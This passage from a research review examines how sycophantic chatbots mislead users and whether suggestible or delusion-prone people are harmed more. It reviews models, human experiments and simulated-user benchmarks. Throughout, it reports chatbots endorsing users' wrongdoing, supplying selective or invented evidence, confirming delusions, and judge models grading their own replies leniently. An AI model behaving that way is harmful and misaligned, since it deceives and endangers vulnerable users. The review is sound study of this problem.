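Ed, who is overconfident, is already 90% sure, so agreement can raise his confidence by at most 10 points. But overconfident people may get more agreement because they sound certain, and a small rise in confidence could be enough to make them act. The same review linked susceptibility to misinformation with narcissism, which is a reason not to assume that self-assured people are safe.

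**Trust in AI.** Carla would score normally on the Gudjonsson scale but believes what computers tell her. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of general-knowledge questions in which believing a chatbot was intelligent was a better predictor of how far it changed people's minds than believing it was conscious. Different kinds of experience with the technology may have opposite effects. In the robbery experiment, people formed more false memories if they knew AI technology well but had little experience of chatbots. Chan and colleagues found these links in an exploratory analysis, so the results need replication.

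**Proneness to delusion.** Some people form firm beliefs on very little evidence, and a chatbot that keeps supplying evidence for their suspicions could affect them severely. Knowing what constant agreement does to someone who reasons perfectly helps show how much this trait matters.

### How agreement misleads a perfect reasoner

Chandra and colleagues' model, described earlier, assumes identical, rational users. In each round, the user voices either a truth, such as "vaccines are safe", or the corresponding falsehood, each with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. In an impartial round it reports one of them at random, and in a sycophantic round it reports or invents whatever evidence best supports her claim.

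The user then updates by Bayes' rule, which in this case is simple multiplication:

new odds of the falsehood = old odds × (chance of hearing the claim if the falsehood is correct ÷ chance of hearing it if the truth is correct)

A naive user assumes that every round is impartial. To her, a claim that favours the falsehood is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is correct as if it is not, so each such claim multiplies her odds by 1.5. If she starts undecided, twelve in a row raise her odds to about 130 to 1, or more than 99% certainty. The more she believes the falsehood, the more often she states it and the more often the chatbot supports it, which strengthens her belief further.

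Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic rounds from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. At each level they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened significantly more often at every level of sycophancy, even 10%. At 100%, it happened in half of all conversations, and the result depended only on which opinion the user voiced first. A chatbot that made random claims at the same rate, regardless of what the user said, also misled users, but less often.

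Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem, but the rate of false certainty still rose with sycophancy. A chatbot limited to true statements can still choose the ones the user wants to hear.

The informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every rate as equally likely, then infers the rate and the facts together. This protects her considerably, but when 10% to 50% of rounds were sycophantic, she still became certain of the falsehood significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At those rates the chatbot is informative often enough to be worth listening to, and she can't tell whether a supportive reply is flattery or honest evidence. From about 60% the danger declined, because constant agreement revealed the sycophancy. A chatbot that used only true statements was more likely to mislead her than one that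 made things up, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of flattery.

Real users may do worse than the model's informed user. Chandra and colleagues note that Eugene Torres, the accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral. Warnings about false memories also vary in how well they work. A meta-analysis cited by Loftus and colleagues found that warning people after they had encountered misinformation nearly halved its effect on average, but some studies found no benefit and others found that the warning eliminated the misinformation's effect.

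### More confident, but no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion with a model that covers many possible beliefs instead of two. A user sees some data, estimates how likely each hypothesis is, picks one at random, weighted by those estimates, and tells the chatbot which one she picked. An unbiased chatbot replies with an example drawn from the real world. With enough examples, the user converges on the truth if it is among the hypotheses she is considering. A sycophantic chatbot draws its example from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were right, and she takes it for independent evidence.

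The central result is that the chatbot's example does not change users' average belief in each hypothesis. Users pick hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, and the chatbot generates examples from the hypotheses they pick. The examples therefore arrive in the proportions those beliefs predict, which leaves the average unchanged. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit her own hypothesis and becomes more confident in it. If 10 users in 100 start with the right idea, about 10 will have it at the end, but all 100 will feel more confident.

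To test this, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle in which they saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. Every sequence in the instructed conditions below fitted the true rule.

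| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. Their confidence also fell sharply, which was appropriate because most of their guesses were wrong. In a fifth condition, the chatbot praised participants warmly but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This suggests that selective evidence did more harm than praise.

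The experiment's gap between confirming and contradicting sequences (8.4% against 14.1%) could be due to chance. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating when the sequences were random (16.1%, against 1.8% when they confirmed the guess), which may have inflated the 29.5%, though hardly enough to explain a fivefold gap. The task was also a five-minute number puzzle, so the results may not apply to conversations about something like a family quarrel.

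The average change was +5.4, but individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.7. If the changes followed a bell curve, about four in ten users of the ordinary chatbot became less confident. Some of that variation is noise in how people rate themselves. The rest may reflect lasting differences between people, which neither model includes.

### Adding suggestibility to the model

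The model by Chandra and colleagues could include suggestibility in three places. The table uses the model's numbers to show how many supportive claims in a row would make a user 99% sure of a falsehood.

| User | Effect of each claim on the odds | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided and naive | × 1.5 | 12 |
| Naive, but already 80% sure of the falsehood | × 1.5 | 8 |
| Undecided, counts every claim twice | × 2.25 | 6 |
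| Undecided, gives every claim half weight | × 1.22 | 23 |
| Undecided, knows that 80% of rounds are sycophantic | × 1.05 | 104 |

The *prior* is what the user believes at the start, such as Ed's conviction or someone else's suspicion. It has little to do with suggestibility, but a study that ignored it could mistake people with strong prior beliefs for suggestible ones.

*Trust in the source* sets how much weight a user gives each claim. Carla trusts the chatbot fully, like the naive user, and someone who counted each claim twice would need only half as many to become equally convinced. This parameter is the closest match to suggestibility as the Gudjonsson scale measures it, since a trusting user accepts whatever the source says. But a user who gives every claim extra weight will also change her mind faster when the chatbot offers evidence against her view.

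The third place is *failure to discount agreement*. If a user knows that 80% of rounds are sycophantic and states the falsehood, she should expect a supportive reply 92% of the time if she is right and 88% of the time if she is wrong. Support therefore multiplies the odds that she is right by only 0.92 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.05. After twelve supportive claims she should be 63% sure, while the naive user is over 99% sure. A contradictory reply can't be flattery, so it should still shift the odds against her by the full factor of 1.5.

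Failure to discount is the most dangerous of the three in a conversation with a sycophant, but the Gudjonsson scale doesn't measure it because the interviewer in that test never agrees with the participant. Researchers could measure it by telling participants that a chatbot agrees with users most of the time, having them discuss factual questions with it, and recording how much its agreement still raises their confidence.

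### Users who update their beliefs differently

Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots and users can amplify each other's beliefs. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, the user states it more strongly, and the stronger statement shapes the chatbot's next reply. They compare the result to a *folie à deux*, in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. They expect the mechanism to affect most people mildly and people with certain mental health conditions more severely.

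The clearest example Dohnány and colleagues give is psychosis. People with psychosis tend to "jump to conclusions", forming confident beliefs on minimal evidence, and may give new information too much weight relative to their existing beliefs. They correspond to the user in the table who counts each claim twice and needs six claims instead of twelve. Dohnány and colleagues also describe people who may be vulnerable for reasons other than faster updating. Socially anxious people may prefer a companion that can't reject them, and lonely people may talk to it for longer, which increases their dose and leaves them with fewer people to contradict it.

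To test the idea, they simulated 300 ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Each additional point of paranoia in a user's message predicted an increase of 0.45 points in the next message, compared with 0.37 points for a chatbot's message.

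The 0.45 measures how this chatbot responds to paranoid messages. The 0.37 comes from a language model simulating a paranoid person, so it can't show how a patient would respond, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which analyses real conversations, provides better evidence that users and chatbots influence each other.

Overweighting new information can't explain lasting delusions by itself, because a user who did this would also quickly drop a false belief when a friend or doctor contradicted it. For the belief to last, the user must hear little from anyone else or discount contradiction more than agreement. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by introducing a second source that disagrees with the chatbot. Users who overweight whatever they heard last should then recover quickly, unlike users who discount contradiction more than agreement.

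## Experiments in which people talk to sycophantic chatbots

A mathematical model can show how a chatbot's agreement might mislead people, but researchers need experiments to measure how much real users change and which users change most. Since 2024, they have run more than a dozen, with over 9,000 participants in total. These experiments provide good evidence about average effects but much weaker evidence about differences between users.

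### How often models take the user's side

Before testing any people, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models available in 2025 endorsed what a user had done. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user in 87% of the replies that took a side, compared with 39% for replies written by people. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where voters had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the behaviour 47% of the time, with rates ranging from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for a DeepSeek model.

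On the Reddit posts, the models had to give a verdict for or against the poster. For advice and harmful behaviour, most replies took no explicit side, and the percentages leave these out. According to counts in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user in 19% of all its replies to requests for advice, while people did so in 12% of theirs. The models take the user's side more than people do, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers treat neutral replies.

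### Three experiments about being in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments (they filed their plans before collecting data) with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma. In one dilemma, a man tells relatives about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's Christmas gathering, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read an AI reply that either defended or criticised him. They then wrote to the other person in the dilemma and rated, as if they were the man, how right he had been.

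In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated themselves after the sycophantic version than after the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
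|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemmas, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Written dilemmas, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Willingness to repair means readiness to apologise, make things better or change one's behaviour. Nobody checked whether participants in the live study did any of these things. The messages in the written dilemmas are slightly closer to a measure of behaviour. In those, 75% of participants who read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the sycophantic one.

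A warm, chatty tone did not significantly change the sycophantic reply's effect on either rating. Neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply, although they trusted the supposed human more. A label reminding users that they are talking to an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, and those in the live study said they were more likely to use that chatbot again. Doing so would expose them to more sycophancy.

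### Agreement compared with disapproval

The live study instructed its comparison model to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and its sycophantic model to take the opposite view. Participants rated how much they felt in the right only after the conversation, averaging about 5.2 in the sycophantic group and about 4.2 in the comparison group. Without earlier ratings or a neutral chatbot for comparison, it is unclear whether agreement raised the ratings, disapproval lowered them, or both.

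A disapproving model is a reasonable comparison for the written dilemmas, where a crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong and an honest adviser might well say so. It is harder to defend for the real conflicts, which the researchers chose because they were ambiguous. For those, a model that condemned every user was probably about as unreliable as one that excused them all.

A follow-up experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic AI with neutral AI in 1,099 people who considered interpersonal conflicts. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict the live study, which measured whether people felt they were in the right, not whether they blamed someone else. But it suggests that part of the live study's one-point effect may come from the critical chatbot's disapproval.

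This also makes it harder to identify susceptible users. If Ana, who tends to accept what others tell her, had been in the live study, the critical chatbot could have lowered her rating a lot and the sycophantic one raised it a little. She would look highly susceptible to sycophancy even though she was mostly susceptible to criticism.

### Which traits changed the effect

None of the three experiments included a test of suggestibility or compliance. Participants answered questions about their attitude to AI, their use of it, their age, gender and race, and the "Big Five" personality traits. Of these traits, agreeableness is probably the closest to compliance, but it also covers kindness and trust, and the questionnaire had only two questions on each trait.

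Cheng and colleagues tested about 20 of these characteristics as moderators. With that many tests, one or two will usually look significant by chance, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence. Only attitude to AI remained significant after it. In the first written experiment, each extra point on the attitude scale added 0.31 points to the effect of sycophancy on how much participants felt they were in the right. The live study did not confirm this (p = 0.08 before correction).

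Each extra point of positive attitude to AI strengthened the effect on willingness to repair by 0.21 points in the first written experiment and by 0.20 in the live study. Neither result was significant after correction, but pooling them gives a p-value of about 0.0002, which would remain significant. The pattern fits Carla, who thinks computers are impartial, but it was picked out after the fact, so it needs a fresh test.

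However, participants reported their attitude to AI after the conversation. A chatbot that persuaded someone they had been right might also have improved their opinion of AI, which would make attitude look like a moderator even if it had no influence.

The same objection applies more strongly to Cheng and colleagues' finding, in the second written experiment, that the effect was larger among people who considered the adviser objective. People rated the adviser after reading its reply, and anyone the reply had convinced would naturally call it objective.

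### How large a hidden group could be

Cheng and colleagues concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible, partly because few traits moderated the effect. To judge that conclusion, we need to know the experiment's statistical power, the chance that it would detect a difference of a given size if one existed.

The live study's average effect of 1.03 points has a standard error of about 0.115, which can be worked out from its confidence interval. A test that uses the usual 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if that effect is at least 2.8 standard errors. (An estimate must reach 1.96 to be significant, and the other 0.84 allows for bad luck in the sample.)

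Suppose a share *p* of the sample belongs to a susceptible group. The standard error of the difference between the group's effect and everyone else's is:

0.115 ÷ √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

For a group making up 5% of the sample, this is 0.115 ÷ 0.218, or 0.53 points, and multiplying by 2.8 gives 1.5 points. The table shows the smallest extra effect that the study would probably have detected for groups of different sizes, first with a single planned test and then with a correction for 21 tests.

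| Group's share of sample | People in group | Extra effect, one test | Extra effect, 21 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 160 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 80 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 40 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 16 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

If sycophancy affected 5% of participants by 1.5 points more than everyone else, the observed average would mean an effect of about 2.4 points for that group and just under 1 point for the rest. The study could therefore easily have missed a group that sycophancy affected twice as much as other people.

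The study has little chance of detecting smaller groups. To be detected, a 2% group would need a total effect of about 3.3 points, but someone who would have rated themselves 4.2 after the critical chatbot can rise by only 2.8 points before reaching the top of the scale. The study could detect such a group only if the critical chatbot also lowered its members' self-ratings well below everyone else's.

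The study was much better at detecting a trend in which the effect grows steadily with a trait. All 800 people contribute to that estimate, so its standard error is 0.115 points per standard deviation of the trait. A single test would probably have detected a trend of about 0.32 points per standard deviation, or about 0.45 after the correction. With a trend of 0.32, the effect would be about 1.35 points for people one standard deviation above average on the trait and 0.7 points for people one standard deviation below.

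These calculations assume that the group splits evenly between the two chatbots, that its ratings vary as much as other people's, and that the researchers can identify its members perfectly. Real measurements are noisier. If the study had used the Gudjonsson scale, which has a reliability of 0.78, the true trend would have to be about 0.36 points. With the online version's Yield score, which had a reliability of only 0.43, it would have to be about 0.49 points.

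The null results are therefore some evidence against a strong, steady trend with agreeableness or the other traits that Cheng and colleagues measured. They provide almost no evidence against the existence of a small group of highly susceptible users, and no evidence about suggestibility, because nobody measured it.

Recruitment and screening may also have kept out the most susceptible people. Participants came from Prolific, a paid survey website. The live study used low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and it removed 32 of 832 participants for failing an attention check. Such exclusions are sensible, but people with poor memory or comprehension tend to be suggestible and may also fail these checks more often.

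### Politics and self-image

Experiments on political opinions allow more informative comparisons. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three, with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. The first experiment had 1,083 Americans in four groups. Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had instructions to validate the views of one group, instructions to question the views of another, and no special instructions for the third. The fourth group chatted about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their opinion on gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the conversation.

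The researchers had ratings from both times and a group that never discussed politics, so they could separate the effects of agreement and disagreement. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. Agreement therefore has an effect beyond the absence of criticism, at least for political opinions. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

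The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. Some chatbots supplied one-sided facts, while others only validated or disagreed. The changes in attitude came from the one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment of the conversation depended on the validation. Similarly, in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, selective evidence seemed to mislead people more than praise did. If this holds generally, a developer that removed the compliments but left the selective facts would make its chatbot less pleasant without making it much safer.

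Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic conversations made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Ed, who is sure his sister was at fault, would have little reason to distrust a chatbot that agreed with him.

These headline results are averages, so they leave open who changed.

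### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim and colleagues studied close relationships in five preregistered experiments with 3,075 people, using a neutral chatbot as the main comparison. Ordinary models lean towards agreement, so the researchers had a model write each neutral reply and then prompted it again to remove any validating language.

In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and then thought about raising the same problem with someone close to them. After the sycophantic conversation, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations).

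The longest experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The group with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The gap between their willingness to seek advice from the chatbot and from friends or family was also 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. But they spent as much time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

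Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more certain than the neutral group. They also did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, whereas participants in the political experiments did. The political participants had just finished a short discussion when they rated themselves, so the boost to their self-image may fade with time, or personal advice may not produce it.

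Ibrahim and colleagues planned in advance to test whether the effects in their three-week experiment were larger for people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice. None made a significant difference. This is better evidence on trust than an attitude measured after a conversation, and it counts against the idea that people like Carla are at much greater risk.

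However, the experiment was too small for these null results to be reassuring. With about 340 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a trait's influence only if each standard deviation of the trait changed the effect by at least about 0.21 standard deviations. The average effects were only about 0.2. The experiment could therefore have missed a trait even if people one standard deviation above average on it suffered twice the usual effect and people one standard deviation below suffered none.

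The tests also covered only the four primary outcomes, which did not include satisfaction with social interactions. A difference in averages can't establish Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy can have lasting effects even on "the median user".

### Leading questions from an agreeable chatbot

An earlier experiment by Chan and colleagues is still the closest to a suggestibility test. Among its 200 participants, those who answered an agreeable chatbot's misleading questions about a robbery remembered 36.4% of the five false details as true, compared with 10.8% for people who had answered no questions beforehand. The group with the agreeable chatbot was also about half a point more confident in its false memories on a scale from 0 to 3, and a difference remained a week later.

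The chatbot agreed with participants, but if one doubted any of the five false details, it was instructed to reply that the answer didn't fit the evidence. When one participant wrote, "I'm not sure there was a robber with a tattoo," the chatbot answered that this did not match its records and that the tattoo was easy to miss, but still praised the observation. The participant later reported having seen the tattoo, although no robber had one.

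This exchange resembles the second half of the Gudjonsson scale, where the interviewer criticises people's answers and asks again. The chatbot's effect therefore comes from both confirming false answers and pressing people to change correct ones. People with high Shift scores should be especially vulnerable to this pressure, but a typical sycophantic chatbot would not have applied it, because it would have agreed that there was no tattoo.

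Chan and colleagues describe several traits as moderators. People with little experience of chatbots, more experience of AI in general or more interest in crime investigations formed more false memories. But the analysis pooled all four groups to look for traits that predicted false memories, and did not test whether those traits made the agreeable chatbot more harmful than the survey or the scripted chatbot. People interested in crime might have formed more false memories in any of the groups.

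Age, gender and education, the three traits named in the preregistered hypothesis, did not predict false memories. The analysis also included attitude to AI, trust in the chatbot and enjoyment of hard thinking, none of which was a significant predictor, but it did not include suggestibility.

People in the group that used the agreeable chatbot had an average of 1.82 false memories out of five, with a standard deviation of 1.24. This spread doesn't by itself show that some people were much more susceptible than others. If everyone in the group had the same 36.4% chance of accepting each false detail, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.08. With only 50 people in the group, the small remaining difference could also be noise.

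In a later experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, and some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them more.

That chatbot introduced its own falsehoods instead of agreeing with the user's, so the experiment did not test sycophancy. But suggestibility scores should be best at predicting this kind of influence. An experiment could first give people the Gudjonsson scale, then compare a chatbot like this with one that only confirms their own mistakes. This could show whether the scores predict harm from both chatbots or only from the one that introduces falsehoods.

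### Checking that the chatbot was sycophantic

Telling a model to be sycophantic does not guarantee that it will be, or that it will differ from the comparison model only in its agreement. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, offer a way to check. People read a conversation and rate the chatbot from 1 to 5 on eight statements, which cover three aspects of sycophancy:

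- **Uncritical agreement**, with statements such as "Supported A's viewpoint", where A is the user.
- **Obsequiousness**, such as "Showed excessive flattery".
- **Excitement**, such as "Appeared excited to engage with A".

Rehani and colleagues tested the scale on conversations supplied by Rathje, in which the chatbot was told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. The instructions clearly worked, as the agreeable chatbot scored higher in both samples. In one sample of 291 people, it scored 4.09 and the challenging chatbot 2.70, a gap of 2.32 standard deviations. In another sample of 295, the gap was 1.57 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the agreeable chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the challenging one 95% of the time in the first sample and 87% in the second.

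Scoring agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately can show what the instructions changed. The two chatbots differed greatly in agreement and obsequiousness, but by only about half a standard deviation in excitement. Isolating agreement requires chatbots that differ greatly in agreement and only slightly in the other two aspects. These chatbots would not meet that standard because the agreeable one also flattered people much more, so either behaviour could cause a difference in outcomes.

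Three language models also rated 838 conversations on the same scale. Their ratings of the two chatbots differed by about 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations, more than people's ratings did. Rehani and colleagues take this as evidence that automated raters can rate such conversations. But the models' ratings of excitement also differed by more than 3.5 standard deviations, while people's differed only slightly. The models may have based all their scores for a chatbot on one overall judgment of it. They are therefore useful for checking that two chatbots differ, but can't reliably show that the difference is limited to one trait.

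The scale would be especially helpful for finding susceptible users. Two people using the same chatbot with the same instructions can receive different amounts of sycophancy, because models respond to how people write. If raters scored every participant's transcript, researchers could see whether Ana received more agreement than Ed or reacted more strongly to the same amount. Comparing people with similar scores would only partly separate these two explanations, because whatever led someone to draw out more agreement might also affect how they responded to it.

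### The trial nobody seems to have run

No published trial appears to have measured people's suggestibility or proneness to delusion and then randomly assigned them to a sycophantic or a comparison chatbot. There is therefore no direct experimental evidence on whether sycophancy harms suggestible people more than others.

Money is probably not the obstacle, since adding 20 minutes of suggestibility tests for 800 people would cost about $3,200 at the rate paid in the live study by Cheng and colleagues ($4 for 20 minutes). The Gudjonsson interview is a larger burden, because 800 interviews of 15 minutes each would take 200 hours of an interviewer's time. A trial of 800 people could detect a steady, fairly strong trend with suggestibility. To detect a distinct group that makes up 5% of people, it would have to recruit many more members of that group than a random sample contains.

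## Tests with simulated vulnerable users

The people most at risk are hard to recruit for a trial, and it is hard to justify giving a sycophantic chatbot to someone with psychosis. Simulated users avoid both problems, because a researcher can generate hundreds of them and nobody gets hurt. But a simulated user has no beliefs to change, so researchers can't use one to measure how much a real person's beliefs would change.

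### How a test runs

The researcher writes a persona, which describes a user's traits, circumstances and aims. A language model plays this persona in a conversation with the chatbot under test, which usually receives only the messages. A judge model then scores the chatbot's replies against a written scale, and the researcher compares the average scores for different personas.

A persona based on Ana might describe her as doubting her memory, being easily persuaded and wanting to hear that her sister was at fault. The simulated Ana writes, "Maybe I'm overreacting, but I think she's jealous of me," and the conversation continues for ten turns. The judge model then rates how much the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs, giving it 7 out of 10. If the chatbot gets 4 when the persona is based on the self-assured Ed, it seems to treat the two users differently.

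Two users' scores can differ even when the chatbot writes exactly the same thing to both, because the same advice can be riskier for one of them. A good test distinguishes this effect from differences in what the chatbot writes.

### The same answer for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a judge model score the same chatbot answers with different information about the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance, modelled on Reddit posts and free of personal details. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. The judge, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once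 with a client's profile.

The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user. With the profile of a highly vulnerable client, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Scores for clients with low vulnerability stayed the same or rose slightly. Scores for clients with medium vulnerability fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones.

This drop reflects the consequences of following the advice for people like Dev, who is no easier to persuade than anyone else but could lose his home over a mistake.

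Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether users could solve the problem by describing their situation. They added one, three or five personal details to each question and collected new answers. Some versions used the details that regular chatbot users said they would most likely mention, and others used those that the professionals considered most relevant to safety. The choice made little difference, because the two top-five lists for health questions shared an average of 4.5 details. Disclosure raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user.

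Nobody checked the judge model's scores against experts' scores. A model that has just received a list of someone's misfortunes might mark down any answer, including a good one. Researchers could test for this by including answers that experts consider safe even for very vulnerable clients. Kempermann and colleagues also did not test sycophancy, which they class as a risk that applies to all users. Their own method gives a reason to doubt this, since "you're right to stop speaking to her" is worse advice for Dev than for someone with their own flat.

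### When the chatbot behaves differently

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, a test of whether chatbots treat some users worse. Its simulated users have one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each user also has one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each of the 30 resulting users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judge model scored them from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including sycophancy.

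The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and best with those who had OCD. But diagnosis alone is a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave, because the user's aim also matters. Replies to users with OCD were generally safe, but became more concerning when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan a risky action.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six aims, and the chatbots behaved significantly better with them. The chatbots may still have applied the same standards to all users. Agreeing with a healthy person's beliefs is usually harmless, so a chatbot that agreed equally with everyone would score worse with users who had delusions.

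Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Anthropic's own models had played the users and judged the replies, so Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest. Separately, they found that judge models scored their own replies more leniently than other judges did, so a developer shouldn't use a model to grade its own replies. Newer models have since replaced all nine chatbots.

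The simulated users had instructions to draw out unsafe replies. The scores therefore show how well chatbots resist pressure from different types of user, but they don't measure how often real people with psychosis receive bad advice.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) compared more closely matched simulated users. From 40 publicly reported cases, they developed 30 personas who believed that an AI was sentient or godlike, depended on one emotionally, or thought they had a spiritual mission. Each persona had two versions. Both became more distressed over 16 turns and ended up talking about harming themselves or others, but only one was delusional. Any difference in the chatbot's behaviour should therefore come mainly from the delusion rather than the distress.

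Across 4,200 conversations, the six models responded very differently to delusions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. During the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B pointed the user towards help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion but in only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B instead intervened more often when the user was delusional. Delusional users can therefore be treated worse than other users by one model and better by another.

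When Aquilina and colleagues had the weaker models assess the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the final turns, with or without a delusion, so their failure was not due to missing the distress. It was linked to accepting what the user said. In delusional conversations, long runs of replies that accepted the user's premise went with fewer interventions (correlation −0.44), while in the other conversations they went with slightly more (0.26). Sympathy for the user's feelings showed no such difference between the two kinds of conversation.

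The model was less likely to confirm delusions when it first assessed whether the user was delusional and then drafted guidance for its reply. But this is a form of screening and has the same weakness as the English scheme for vulnerable suspects. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns in which the user was only distressed.

### Replaying a conversation

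Simulated users react to what the chatbot writes, so the conversation differs from one chatbot to the next. Testers can instead give every chatbot the same conversation history and score only its next reply.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from the real chats of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. A judge model checked each new reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or attributing grand significance to the user's ideas.

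In the original chats, mostly with GPT-4o, the chatbot showed the delusional behaviours in 86% of the replies scored for them. GPT-5.4 did so in 16% and a version of Grok 4.20 in 70%. The rate of sycophantic behaviour ranged from 10% for a small Qwen model to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 62% in the original chats.

These comparisons make newer models look better than they should. The researchers chose the excerpts because the original chatbot misbehaved in them, so almost any second attempt would look like an improvement. When they ran GPT-4o again, its rate of delusional behaviour fell from 86% to 50%. GPT-5.4 is still much safer than this fairer baseline of 50%, but Grok 4.20 is worse.

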